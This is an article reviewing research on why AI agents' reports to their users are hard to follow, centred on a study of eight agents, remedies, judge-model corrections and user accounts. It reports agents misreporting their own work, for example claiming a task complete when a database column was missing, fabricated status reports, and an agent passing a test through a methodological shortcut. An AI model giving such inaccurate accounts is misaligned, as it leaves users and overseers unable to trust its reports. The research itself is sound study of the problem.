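Differences between the scores help locate the problem. If a report has no information gaps but readers answer the questions wrongly, it has probably omitted something or misled them. If it has gaps but readers answer correctly, the unexplained names may not matter for the decision. If it does well on both tests but fails the check against the record, readers can understand it, but it does not describe the work accurately.

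With 100 independent reports and a failure rate near one half, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Reports from the same session tend to share labels, so the true margin is larger. Jiang and colleagues account for this by resampling whole collaborations instead of single reports when they estimate uncertainty.

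## An experiment on the replies of eight AI agents

Jiang and colleagues collected 480 reports from eight AI agents, including the one that mentioned R07 and R09. Their reader model failed 54 percent of these reports for information gaps, unanswered requests or the wrong language.

### The projects and the failure rates

Each agent worked on the same four projects. Two were research projects, about mislabelled examples and answering questions on long documents. The other two were business projects, about subscription pricing and redesigning an onboarding process. For each project, a script sent the agent 15 messages over three sessions. This produced 60 reports per agent, some in English and some in Chinese.

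The agents searched a collection of sources and ran simulations. A program computed the simulation results from fixed formulas, so the same design always gave the same outcome. An agent could take up to 30 tool-calling turns per message, though most took far fewer. A turn is one model output with one or more tool calls.

| Agent's model | Reports that failed | 95% interval | Median turns before a report | Failed after no turns | Failed after one or two | Failed after three or more |
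|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 75–90% | 5 | 67% | 56% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% | 53–77% | 4 | 71% | 50% | 71% |
| MiniMax M3 | 53% | 37–70% | 1 | 43% | 58% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 43–60% | 2 | 43% | 42% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 42–62% | 1 | 56% | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 50% | 33–67% | 1 | 63% | 37% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 38–57% | 1 | 39% | 44% | 63% |
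| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 22–42% | 1 | 20% | 24% | 54% |
| All | 54% | 48–60% | 2 | 48% | 40% | 70% |

Reports failed far more often after three or more turns than after one or two. This difference appears within each of the eight agents, so it isn't only because the agents that worked the most also had the highest failure rates. With every agent weighted equally, the failure rate is 67 percent after three or more turns and 42 percent after one or two.

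Reports that followed no tool calls failed more often than those that followed one or two turns. This may be because the agent's context already contained names from earlier work on the project. Requests that an agent could answer without a tool may also have been of a different kind.

The agents are hard to compare because they did very unequal amounts of work. The published percentages imply that Claude Opus 5 wrote 45 of its 60 reports after three or more turns, and GPT-5.6 Sol only 13. Across all eight agents, a quarter of reports were written after no turns, 36 percent after one or two, and 39 percent after three or more. If both agents had matched this mix and kept their own failure rates in each group, Claude Opus 5 would have failed on about 72 percent of its reports and GPT-5.6 Sol on about 35 percent. Unequal work therefore seems to explain about 15 of the 52 percentage points between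 their actual failure rates. It may explain more, because "three or more" covers anything from three turns to thirty.

### Kinds of failure

Jiang and colleagues had a model sort the information gaps into four categories. The model agreed with two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The table also includes the two other ways a report could fail.

| Kind of failure | Example | Share of the 258 failed reports |
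|---|---|---|
| Pointer to material the requester has not seen | "R03", the identifier of a source | 46% |
| Coined label | "crn_hierbm25_L" | 42% |
| Request not answered | A list of the changes made, without the result | 28% |
| Unexplained term from the field | "CUPED adjustment" | 24% |
| Wrong language | A report in English to someone who wrote in Chinese | 7% |
| Missing background | A plan to confirm that "the difference between 80.2 and 76.0 is stable", without the sample size | 2% |

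The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many reports failed in several ways. Of the 258 failed reports, 222 contained at least one information gap. The other 36 failed only because they did not answer the request or were in the wrong language.

Some of these gaps are worse than others. An expert on retrieval would recognise BM25, a standard method for ranking documents, in "crn_hierbm25_L", but could only guess at the rest. CUPED, by contrast, is an established statistical method for making online experiments more precise. Some people who ask for work on subscription pricing will know it and others can look it up, so unexplained terms are the most debatable category.

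The agents also failed in different ways. Coined labels appeared in 65 percent of Claude Opus 5's failed reports. MiniMax M3 did not answer the request in 44 percent of its failed reports, and Qwen3.6 Plus wrote a fifth of its failed reports in the wrong language. An instruction to define names would not help with the last two problems.

None of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 failed reports contained an unexplained coined label. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the work itself does not force such labels into a report. GPT-5.6 Sol usually took only one turn and never needed its context compacted, so it may have had fewer labels to use. But MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.6 Plus also usually took one turn and never needed compaction, and coined labels appeared in 31 and 27 percent of their failed reports. This supports the conclusion for short pieces of work. It is uncertain whether GPT-5.6 Sol would still avoid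 unexplained labels after as much work as Claude Opus 5 did, because only 13 of GPT-5.6 Sol's reports followed three or more turns.

### Where the coined labels first appeared

The failed reports contained 198 coined labels. Jiang and colleagues searched each agent's context to find where each label first occurred. Of the labels, 24 percent first occurred in a file that the agent had written, 6 percent in the text of another tool call, and 23 percent in the project memory, which holds the agent's own documents from earlier sessions. Together, these account for 53 percent.

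Because the search started from labels that had caused a problem, it does not show how many labels stayed in the notes or how many reached a report with an explanation. If agents wrote down hundreds of labels and explained nearly all of them, the notes would be a less important cause than the 53 percent suggests.

An agent may also repeat some labels just because they are in its context. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models and found that they are more likely to output a sentence if it appears in the prompt, even when it doesn't answer the question. For example, a model asked which country Tokyo is in is more likely to output "Paris is part of France" if the prompt contains that sentence.

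The effect weakened as models got larger, and the largest model Liu and Chu tested had 72 billion parameters, so it may matter less for the most capable agents. Liu and Chu reduced the effect without hurting the model's performance by turning off 2 to 4 percent of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Researchers could do the same to an agent with downloadable weights and count how many labels still appeared in its reports.

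### Writing the same report under six conditions

To test remedies, Jiang and colleagues chose 256 points at which an agent had to report, 32 for each agent. They left the earlier work unchanged and had the agent rewrite the report under six conditions. In three, the agent wrote in its working context, which contained all its earlier steps. In the other three, it wrote in a new conversation that contained what the requester had seen and either the work record or a list of results.

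One of the added instructions was a notice in the system prompt. It informed the agent that the user had seen only their own messages and the agent's earlier reports, and none of its tool calls, outputs or notes. The other was a message with requirements, which the agent received just before it wrote the report. This message repeated the notice and then asked the agent to:

- answer the latest message first;
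- state what it had done, the result and the next step;
- say where the user could check the evidence;
- define any name the user had not seen.

| Condition | Where the agent wrote | Failure rate | Errors and omissions per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | Working context | 0.52 | 1.41 |
| Notice | Working context | 0.50 | 1.34 |
| Requirements | Working context | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| Work record | New conversation | 0.47 | 1.37 |
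| List of results | New conversation | 0.49 | 1.45 |
| Work record and requirements | New conversation | 0.42 | 1.16 |

Only the two conditions with requirements lowered the failure rate by a statistically significant amount. In the working context, the reduction was 9.8 percentage points, with an interval from 3.0 to 16.8. Claude Opus 5 improved the most, with its rate falling from 0.72 to 0.53, and only MiniMax M3 got worse. The remedy only requires adding one short message, and some AI companies recommend similar instructions to developers.

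The notice lowered the rate by 2.7 points, with an interval from −5.2 to 11.2. This result is compatible with no effect, but also with an effect as large as the requirements had. The notice came at the start of the context and the requirements at the end, perhaps tens of thousands of tokens later, so position may explain some of the difference between their effects. The experiment did not test a notice just before the report, or requirements in the system prompt.

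Moving to a new conversation made little difference. This is surprising if old wording holds writers back, as Holliway suspected it did for schoolchildren revising their descriptions, but the move did not fully remove the old wording. The work record still contained every label, and the agent had compiled the list of results in its working context, where it could easily have copied the labels into the list.

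The requirements also made the reports more accurate. Errors fell from 0.73 to 0.53 per report and omissions from 0.68 to 0.54. The agents evidently did not have to leave out difficult results to make their reports easier to understand. Asking them to say where the user could check the evidence may have led them to look at it again. But Jiang and colleagues tested the requirements only as a package, so, as with the hospital handoff programme, the results cannot show which part caused the improvement.

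### A second model as editor

Jiang and colleagues also had a second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rewrite each finished report once. It received the request, the work record and the original report, with the same requirements. The failure rate fell from 0.52 to 0.36. Claude Opus 5's rate dropped by 25 percentage points, to 0.47, and GPT-5.6 Sol's halved from 0.25 to about 0.13, but GLM-5.3's stayed at 0.59.

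One of Claude Opus 5's reports stated that "read_file truncates at ~8k characters". The second model changed "read_file" to "the file-viewing tool" in its rewrite. Even this small change required knowing what read_file is, which the model could find out from the work record.

Five annotators judged the original reports and the rewrites at 83 of the 256 points. Each annotator read only one version per point and did not know that there were two. On average, 52 percent of the annotators failed the original and 32 percent failed the rewrite, a reduction of 20 percentage points (interval 10 to 32). The reader model's failure rate on the same reports fell by only 13 percentage points, so using the model did not overstate the benefit. The annotators' results are the experiment's best evidence that a remedy works, because they don't rely on a model's judgement.

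The rewrites had fewer errors per report (0.54 instead of 0.73) and fewer omissions (0.59 instead of 0.68). The reduction in errors may be partly an artefact. The work record left out the system prompt, which contained the project memory, so the checker could count a true statement from memory as an error. The second model had to use only facts from that record, so it may have removed such statements.

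### Choosing among several attempts

Jiang and colleagues also tested how often an agent can produce a usable report if it gets several attempts. They had a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, write 16 reports at each of 100 points, both without added instructions and in a new conversation with the requirements. They counted a report as usable if the reader model accepted it twice.

| Reports drawn | At least one usable, no added instruction | At least one usable, with requirements |
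|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 52% |
| 4 | 65% | 84% |
| 16 | 81% | 97% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model can write a usable report in almost every situation. However, drawing more reports also gives the reader model more chances to accept a bad one. In validation, the reader model passed about one in ten of the reports that most annotators had failed. If its errors were independent, it would accept at least one of 16 bad reports 83 percent of the time. Judging each report twice would reduce this to 16 percent if the two judgements were independent, but the same model with the same prompt will probably repeat many of its mistakes. No human checked the selected reports, so the 97 percent is probably too high.

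This problem affects the results for single reports less. They also improved with the requirements, from 36 to 52 percent, though the new conversation may have contributed.

### Correcting for the reader model's mistakes

The overall failure rate of 54 percent also depends on the reader model. In the validation, it failed 89.5 percent of the reports that most annotators had failed, but also 31.2 percent of those that most had passed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

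true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

= (0.538 − 0.312) / (0.895 − 0.312) = 0.39

To see why this works, suppose that 39 of every 100 reports were really failures. The reader model would correctly fail about 35 of them and wrongly fail about 19 of the other 61. That makes 54 failures per 100 reports, which matches the rate it actually reported. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 25 to 50 percent, but it treats every report as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

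Another correction uses how often annotators agreed with the reader model in the validation. A majority of annotators agreed with its verdict on 83 percent of the reports it failed and disagreed on 21 percent of those it passed. Applying these shares to the 480 reports gives a true failure rate of about 55 percent. Lee and colleagues show that this method goes wrong when the share of true failures in the validation set differs from the share in the reports being corrected. That may well be the case here, since the reader model failed 68 percent of the validation reports and only 54 percent of the 480.

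The 39 percent figure depends on a different assumption, that the reader model makes mistakes at the same rates in both sets. Medical researchers have found that the error rates of diagnostic tests often differ between groups of patients. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of a pregnancy test, which would seem more accurate in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community. Nearly all the women at the clinic are either clearly pregnant or clearly not, while the community includes more women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

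The reader model is also less accurate on borderline reports. It failed 19 percent of the reports that all five annotators had passed, but 50 percent of those that two of the five had failed. Its false alarm rate therefore depends on how many borderline reports a set contains. If the false alarm rate among the 480 reports were 19 percent instead of 31, the first correction would give 49 percent instead of 39.

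The 83 original reports that people judged in the rewriting experiment provide a more direct test. The annotators failed 52 percent of them on average, and the reader model failed 42, or 51 percent. At its validation error rates, the model would have failed about 51 reports. It failed 31 of the rewrites, where those rates predict about 41. In both cases it was less strict than the correction assumes. It still disagreed with the majority of annotators on a fifth of these reports, but its mistakes in the two directions roughly cancelled out.

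These 83 reports came from only ten of the projects' runs, and only two or three people read each version, so the 52 percent figure for them could easily be off by 10 points. But the figure comes from the same experiment as the reports in question, and it makes a true rate near 50 percent more plausible than one of 39 percent.

Correcting each agent's rate separately would be riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 5 percentage points more accurate, but the judges were much worse at assessing its answers. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, the more accurate model appeared 22 or 33 points less accurate than the other, depending on the judge.

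The same correction would give GPT-5.6 Sol a failure rate slightly below zero. Its true rate is probably above zero, because seven of its 60 reports failed to answer the request. The reader model is reliable at judging whether a report answers the request, having agreed with most annotators on 290 of the 300 validation reports. It must therefore wrongly flag fewer of GPT-5.6 Sol's reports than the validation suggests.

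### Effects of the script, the notes and the choice of projects

The script sent every agent the same messages, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves out a requester's reactions. A person might have asked what R07 was, and the agent's explanation would have become part of the requester context. The script instead sent the next request, which an agent could easily take as acceptance of its reply.

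Replacing the script with a language model might not solve this. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 models play customers in the same customer service tasks. The models were more cooperative than the people, gave more information at once and were less likely to object when the agent made a mistake. Agents also succeeded more often with the models. Real requesters could lower the failure rate by asking questions, or raise it by making vague requests.

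The instruction to keep notes and the project memory both resemble what many products do, but they made it easy for labels to end up in the reports. An experiment without notes would show how much this mattered. Agents that search a normal library see authors and titles, and would probably use those instead of numbers such as R07. Reports on real literature surveys may therefore contain fewer pointers to material the reader has not seen, though software work has many similar identifiers, such as ticket numbers.

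The small number of projects also limits how far the results apply to other work. The failure rate ranged from 41 percent for subscription pricing to 66 percent for mislabelled examples. If these four projects were a random sample of everything people ask agents to do, the overall rate would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The published interval of 48 to 60 percent is narrower because it accounts only for chance differences between runs of these projects, not the choice of projects.

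The intervals for individual agents are probably too narrow even for these projects. Each agent's 60 reports come from only four runs, and Jiang and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling those runs. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested this kind of interval on sets of 40 programming tasks. When the tasks came from four software repositories, 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 82 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are far enough apart that their order is clear, but the six agents between them are much harder to rank, especially the five with rates from 48 to 53 percent.

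### Comparison with the theory's predictions

The theory of common ground predicts more information gaps after longer private work, and the higher failure rate after three or more turns fits this. More work also left fewer words for each item, since Claude Opus 5 typically took five turns and GPT-5.6 Sol one, but their reports had similar median lengths of 2,645 and 2,552 characters. The high failure rate after no turns fits less well, unless earlier work explains it. A better test would count all the private work since the project began, and only information gaps instead of every kind of failure.

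The theory also predicts that many labels come from the agent's own notes. The 53 percent figure fits this prediction, although the instruction to keep notes made such a result more likely.

The results fit the theory's prediction about instructions least well. Under the theory, naming the audience should help little, and stating what the reader has and has not seen should help more. None of the six conditions only named the audience. The notice stated what the requester had seen, but it made almost no difference.

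The theory could still be right if the notice was too general. It gave the agent a rule that the agent had to apply to every name in its report. A list of the names the requester had never seen would leave the agent less to work out. The program that finds unexplained identifiers for the reader model could compile much of this list. Giving agents the list just before they report, without asking them to define anything, would test whether they lack the information or fail to use it.

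## Reports from agents in everyday use

People who use agents for their own work complain about reports they cannot understand, whereas the script in the experiment produced no such complaints. The companies that build agents warn of some of the same faults. These accounts cannot be used to estimate how often reports fail, because satisfied readers rarely write about a report. But they describe failures that happened when the reader needed the result, including some that the experiment could not have detected.

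### Anthropic's advice to developers

Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 warns developers that after many tool calls, the model can write "dense arrow-chain shorthand" or refer to thinking the user never saw. Anthropic suggests a system prompt passage that tells the model to write its final message as a "re-grounding". The message should begin with the outcome and then state the one or two things the agent needs from the user, "each explained as if new". The model should drop labels it made up earlier and explain each file name or other identifier in its own clause. It may still use shorthand between tool calls.

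The shop owner's agent might have written "v4b → +3% ordinary, −2% Dec → P2 cost → suspend?" A re-grounded version would read, "Free delivery above 40 euros would pay off in every month except December, when heavy parcels make it too expensive. Do you want to suspend the offer that month?"

The guide also distinguishes between two ways to keep a report short. A writer can leave out details that would not change what the reader does next, or compress the sentences into fragments and abbreviations. Anthropic recommends the first. In the model of the choice between a label and a description, pressure to be brief pushed the writer towards the label, but a writer who mentions fewer things has room to describe each one.

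The guide reports that in Anthropic's tests, telling the model to check every progress claim against a tool result "nearly eliminated" fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. That instruction concerns the faithfulness of reports. The guide gives no test result for its passage on readability and says only that it mitigates the problem. The best measurement of similar advice still comes from the experiment, where the message with requirements lowered the failure rate by about 10 percentage points.

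The faults vary by model. The table adds the descriptions in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* and, for Fable 5.2, *Prompting best practices*.

| Model | What Anthropic says about its messages | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Shorthand, and references to thinking the user never saw | Write the final message for someone who saw none of the work |
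| Claude Opus 5 | Long replies and frequent narration | Ask for brevity, with the outcome first |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Little unexplained jargon, but sometimes dense prose, or a final message about only the last step | Ask for direct statements and a recap that stands on its own |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Sometimes few updates during long runs | Ask for an opening line and regular updates |

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its warning about Fable 5's jargon with one about density. The newer model sometimes writes longer sentences with fewer paragraph breaks. To correct this, Anthropic suggests telling the model to avoid "mannered prose", such as "a dial worth turning" instead of "a parameter worth varying". A reader who knows every name in a dense report could still have trouble following it.

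Fable 5.2 may communicate more clearly than earlier Fable models. Testers found this, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The claim is promotional and includes no number, and the quoted sentence does not specify whether the testers had seen the work they were reading about.

The guide to Opus 5 does not mention jargon or made-up labels, although most of that model's failed reports in the experiment contained such labels. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that a model writes intelligible reports. The guide mainly suggests telling the model to keep responses "focused, brief, and concise", which might encourage it to use labels if it shortens its sentences instead of choosing what to leave out.

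### What the product shows the user

The Fable 5.1 guide also describes a problem caused by a default setting rather than by the model's writing. As it works, the model writes short notes about what it has found and what it will do next. By default, these notes reach the developer's program without their text, which the program must request before it can display them. The agent may therefore have explained a name in a note that the user never received.

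Similarly, the model may run a command to "show" the user a result when the product hides or collapses command output. Anthropic suggests that developers follow each hidden output with a note to the model that begins "Only you see that command's output" and includes an instruction to put anything the user needs to read in its reply.

Unlike the general notice in the experiment, this note is about one item and appears right beside it, so it should work better if the theory of common ground is right. Anthropic gives no measurements, but a developer could test this by generating the same reports with and without the notes.

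The guide's advice on compaction could make reports harder to understand. When the model writes a summary to replace a long history, the guide suggests that it keep names, numbers and exact wording, and stay close to what the user said, but it may condense its own explanations much further. The summary could then keep a label such as "v4b" but drop the sentence that explained it to the owner. The suggested instruction does not require the model to record which names it has already explained, but a line could be added to require this.

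### A user's account of Claude Opus 5

A software developer's blog post, *Pairing with AI #2* (August 2026), describes similar trouble with the "unintelligible output" of Claude Opus 5. The developer had been reviewing a change to a program that suggests alternative text. Opus 5 was apparently explaining that if someone set the program's permissions wrongly, users should still get the suggestions and lose only an acknowledgement and a summary. It called the acknowledgement a garnish and wrote that "garnish shouldn't be able to take the meal down". It also used an emoji of a pair of eyes to refer to the acknowledgement.

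The developer could not tell what the emoji meant or which part of the program the meal stood for. The emoji is an information gap if nothing the developer had seen explained it. The metaphor is a different problem, because even someone who knows the program well has to work out what it means. The post quotes another frustrated user, Matt Pocock, who wrote of Opus, "I built this app and I have no idea what it's saying."

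To fix this, the developer gave Claude Code writing instructions based on Simplified Technical English. The European aerospace industry developed this restricted form of English in the 1980s so that airline mechanics who were not native speakers could follow maintenance manuals. The instructions use only part of the full standard, which has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words. After a few days, the developer called the change "transformational" and reported that Opus 5 no longer used jargon it had invented.

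One of the post's own examples suggests that simplifying sentences doesn't supply a missing explanation, though it may make the gap easier to notice. The original sentence began, "The behavior I deleted the comment about still holds". The improved version states that the behaviour still holds and mentions the deleted comment in a separate sentence. This is easier to read, but it still doesn't identify the behaviour. Both versions also include the phrase "the spec keeps it honest", a kind of metaphor that Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 warns against.

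The post is evidence that the problem bothered at least one experienced user enough that they built a remedy. It is much weaker evidence that the remedy works, because the developer both wrote the instructions and judged the results, over a few days and without comparing reports on the same work. The developer also found that Anthropic's Fable and Sonnet models did not have the problem, although Anthropic had warned of it in Fable 5. The developer may have used a later version or given Fable different work.

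### Corrections in 20,574 coding sessions

Logs of real sessions avoid some of this selection because they include people who never wrote about their experience. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The language model GPT-5.4 searched them for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and 16,118 of the episodes it found passed a second check. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

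Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.6 percent of the episodes. That is about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions, though some sessions probably contained several. Only violations of an explicit constraint (38 percent) and misreadings of what the developer wanted (27 percent) were more common. An episode could belong to more than one category.

In one of these episodes, a developer asked an agent to check again, item by item, that task 211 was complete and that the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place. When the developer tried to use the feature, the program failed because a column was missing from its database. The developer had used the number 211 first, so it didn't make the report hard to understand, but the report was wrong.

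The share of episodes with inaccurate reports grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but developers corrected agents less often per message over the same period, so agents may not have given more false reports. Sessions in which developers ran the agent from a command line were also concentrated in the later months. Inaccurate reports made up 27 percent of episodes in those sessions, compared with 20 percent when developers used the agent in a code editor. The increase was not statistically significant within either group.

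Tang and colleagues have no category for reports that a developer could not understand. They developed their categories from the episodes themselves, and only 0.34 percent of episodes fitted none of them. It would be a mistake to conclude that unintelligible reports are rare, however, for several reasons:

- The analysis counts corrections and objections. A developer who asks "what is v4b?" is doing neither.
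- A developer who skips a puzzling sentence, or misreads it without noticing, leaves nothing in the log to count.
- Many sessions were short exchanges. The median session in a code editor had three messages from the developer, who may have been watching the agent work.
- The sessions end in April 2026, probably before any of the models in Anthropic's guides above came into use.

In one episode, a developer and an agent used the same word with different meanings. The developer asked whether the agent could "paginate" a web page. The agent agreed and made the page load more items as the user scrolled, which it described as pagination. The developer, who apparently expected buttons, asked how to get to the next page. Tang and colleagues classify this as a misreading of the request, but the agent's message also failed as a report. A reader model would probably have passed it, because "pagination"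 is an ordinary term that the developer had used first. The misunderstanding emerged only because the developer tried the page.

Researchers could search the same kind of log for messages in which a developer asks what something in the previous report means. The number of such messages would be a minimum count of the times readers noticed that they were missing information and cared enough to ask about it.

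### Researchers returning to finished runs

Interviews can reveal failures that leave no trace in a log, if the user eventually discovered them. For *Atlas*, a paper on a tool for reviewing agents' work, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or almost daily. The agents' runs lasted from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 participants found it difficult to reconstruct what the agent had decided and why.

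Some users had found serious errors almost by luck. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 items instead of 2,000. Another learned that a faulty condition in the code had invalidated an entire experiment, but only because the result looked suspicious to someone who knew the field. A third confirmed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, but later found a mistake in how it had carried out one part.

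In these cases, the participants lacked information about choices the agent had made. The reports were incomplete, but none of the errors involved an unexplained name. Any researcher would have understood "I used a sample of 20", and that sentence would have been enough to alert them to the problem. One participant described such choices as "forks in the road", where the agent picks one of several reasonable options as a matter of taste and does not mention it. Agreeing on a plan in advance does not solve this, because participants said their plans left many such choices open.

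Reviewing a run also took a long time. One participant's runs usually lasted 5 to 30 minutes, but understanding the output took 30 minutes to an hour. Others spent two hours or more reviewing runs that could last all day. The interviews do not show how much of this time a better report would have saved, since researchers would want to examine plots and code in any case.

Every participant said that they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant to their question. When an agent gave one participant several options and its reasons for each, the participant followed its first recommendation about 80 percent of the time. Clear explanations evidently made this person more willing to accept an agent's choices, but the interviews cannot show whether those choices were good enough to accept.

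Before 14 researchers tried the tool, Suh and colleagues also surveyed them about how they normally review an agent's output. Thirteen skimmed it and prioritized whatever looked important, twelve asked the agent follow-up questions, and only two read everything in order. Seven said they received more than they could fully review.

Despite this, the 14 researchers rated their usual understanding of the agent's decisions at a median of 5 out of 7, although six gave a rating of 3 or less. These ratings seem more positive than the interviews, in which everyone reported difficulty. The interviewers were designing a tool for this problem, so their questions may have drawn out bad experiences. People may also feel they understand a run until they come across an error.

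### A correct result from the wrong method

Sometimes a wrong result gives the reader no reason for suspicion. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group.

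That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the test. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent got its answer. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

In an invented example, four flies move at 2, 4, 5 and 9 millimetres per second. Their average speed is 5, so an agent that looks only at the third fly gets the right answer. In a second group, the fastest fly moves at 13 instead of 9, which raises the average to 6, but the agent still reports 5. No one could tell from the first answer that the method would fail on the second group.

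This is a hard case for anyone who judges an agent by its report. A statement of the average speed would have been clear and would have matched the known answer, but the reader also needed to know how the agent had calculated it. The full record contains this information, though finding it can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

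The laboratory also found a quicker way to check some of the work. In another task, an agent had to decide when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Ryo first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, the analysis has gone wrong at an early stage. Ryo could use the plot without any explanation of the agent's files or labels because the check relies on how flies walk, which a biologist already knows.

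But a plot can look right when the analysis is wrong. Some programming languages count the frames of a video from zero and others from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one frame, and the lines still alternate as they should. If the report states the conversion, the reader can know to check it.

The fieldwork shows that such errors happen but doesn't measure how often. The laboratory chose its tasks to test agents, and its team had a reference answer and a professional interest in how each agent worked. Most people who delegate an analysis do so because they don't have the answer, and they would have had less reason to check how an agent reached a plausible number.

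### Picking out what matters

A report on long work has to leave out most of it, so its value also depends on what the agent chooses to include. Broad tests of agents' work do not measure this choice separately. For example, in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held the models to the same standards as its staff. In the first round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average.

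A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees. This is only indirect evidence about reports, because a model can fall short of that standard in many ways unrelated to what it includes in its reports.

Anthropic's advice to leave out details that would not change what the reader does next requires the agent to judge which details those are. The researcher whose agent used 20 items instead of 2,000 needed to know the number, but an agent could easily have taken it for a minor setting. A developer can reduce the risk by requiring every report to include certain things, such as sample sizes, excluded data and departures from the plan. The reader still depends on the agent's judgement for choices that nobody anticipated.

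## Training experiments on rewards that make text dense or clear

Developers can tell an agent what its report must contain, and they can also train it to write differently. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. How training affects reports depends on what the reward is based on.

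### What common rewards depend on

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check that the answer is correct, however the model words it. For a coding agent, the check may run tests on the files the agent changed, in which case the report does not affect the reward. A length penalty subtracts a small amount from the reward for every token. Ratings from humans, or from a model trained to imitate human raters, depend on what the rater has seen.

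| Reward | What it depends on | What it fails to discourage |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | The answer, or the files the agent changed | Any wording of the report |
| Length penalty | The number of tokens | "v4b", which is shorter than a description |
| Rating by someone who has read the work record | The report and the record | "v4b", because the rater knows what it means |
| Rating by someone who has only the requester context | The report and what the requester has seen | A plausible false statement |

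A rater who has read the work record will not notice that information is missing, and may even prefer the label because it is short. Like Camerer's students, this rater would probably find it hard to ignore what they know.

### Verifiable rewards leave the wording open

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study how far a model's writing can move away from human language when it trains on verifiable rewards. In their setting, the model reads a question, writes out some reasoning and then gives an answer. Its expected reward is

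reward = sum over all possible reasoning texts of (probability of the text × probability of a correct answer after it)

If the model replaces a clear explanation with gibberish that leads to the right answer just as often, the sum stays the same. Sullivan and Koller prove that such training therefore puts no limit on the drift. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, does put a limit on it because the examples fix the wording.

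Sullivan and Koller then trained three small models on school maths problems, either with verifiable rewards or by imitating worked solutions. Other small models tried to guess each answer from the first part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were worse after training with verifiable rewards than after imitation, even between versions with similar accuracy. Copies of the same model trained in separate runs also had more trouble following each other's reasoning, so their reasoning had diverged.

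Qwen showed no such drift. It could already solve about 61 percent of the problems before training, and Sullivan and Koller think that drift mainly occurs when a model has to discover new methods. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from three models and one set of problems.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift counts every departure from the way people write, even making fewer mistakes than they do. By this measure, a model that wrote flawless English and never gave a wrong answer would have drifted infinitely far. The proof therefore doesn't show that clear writing reduces accuracy.

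Better evidence of a trade-off between clarity and performance comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model that mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller, a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning easier to read but lowered the model's performance. But an agent writes its report after finishing the work, so making the report clearer need not make the work worse.

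### Difficult grammar in current models' writing

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tested whether current models use grammar that readers find difficult. (Thomas Clark, the first author, is not the Herbert Clark of the tangram experiments.) They collected text from nine recent large models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and from five small open ones. Each large model held ten chats, looked for bugs in five software projects and wrote 70 essays. From the software sessions, they analysed only the model's final message, so these texts are reports.

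They counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. The examples in this table are invented.

| Feature | Example | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Rare sequences of words | "the profit-checked month" | The reader cannot predict the next word |
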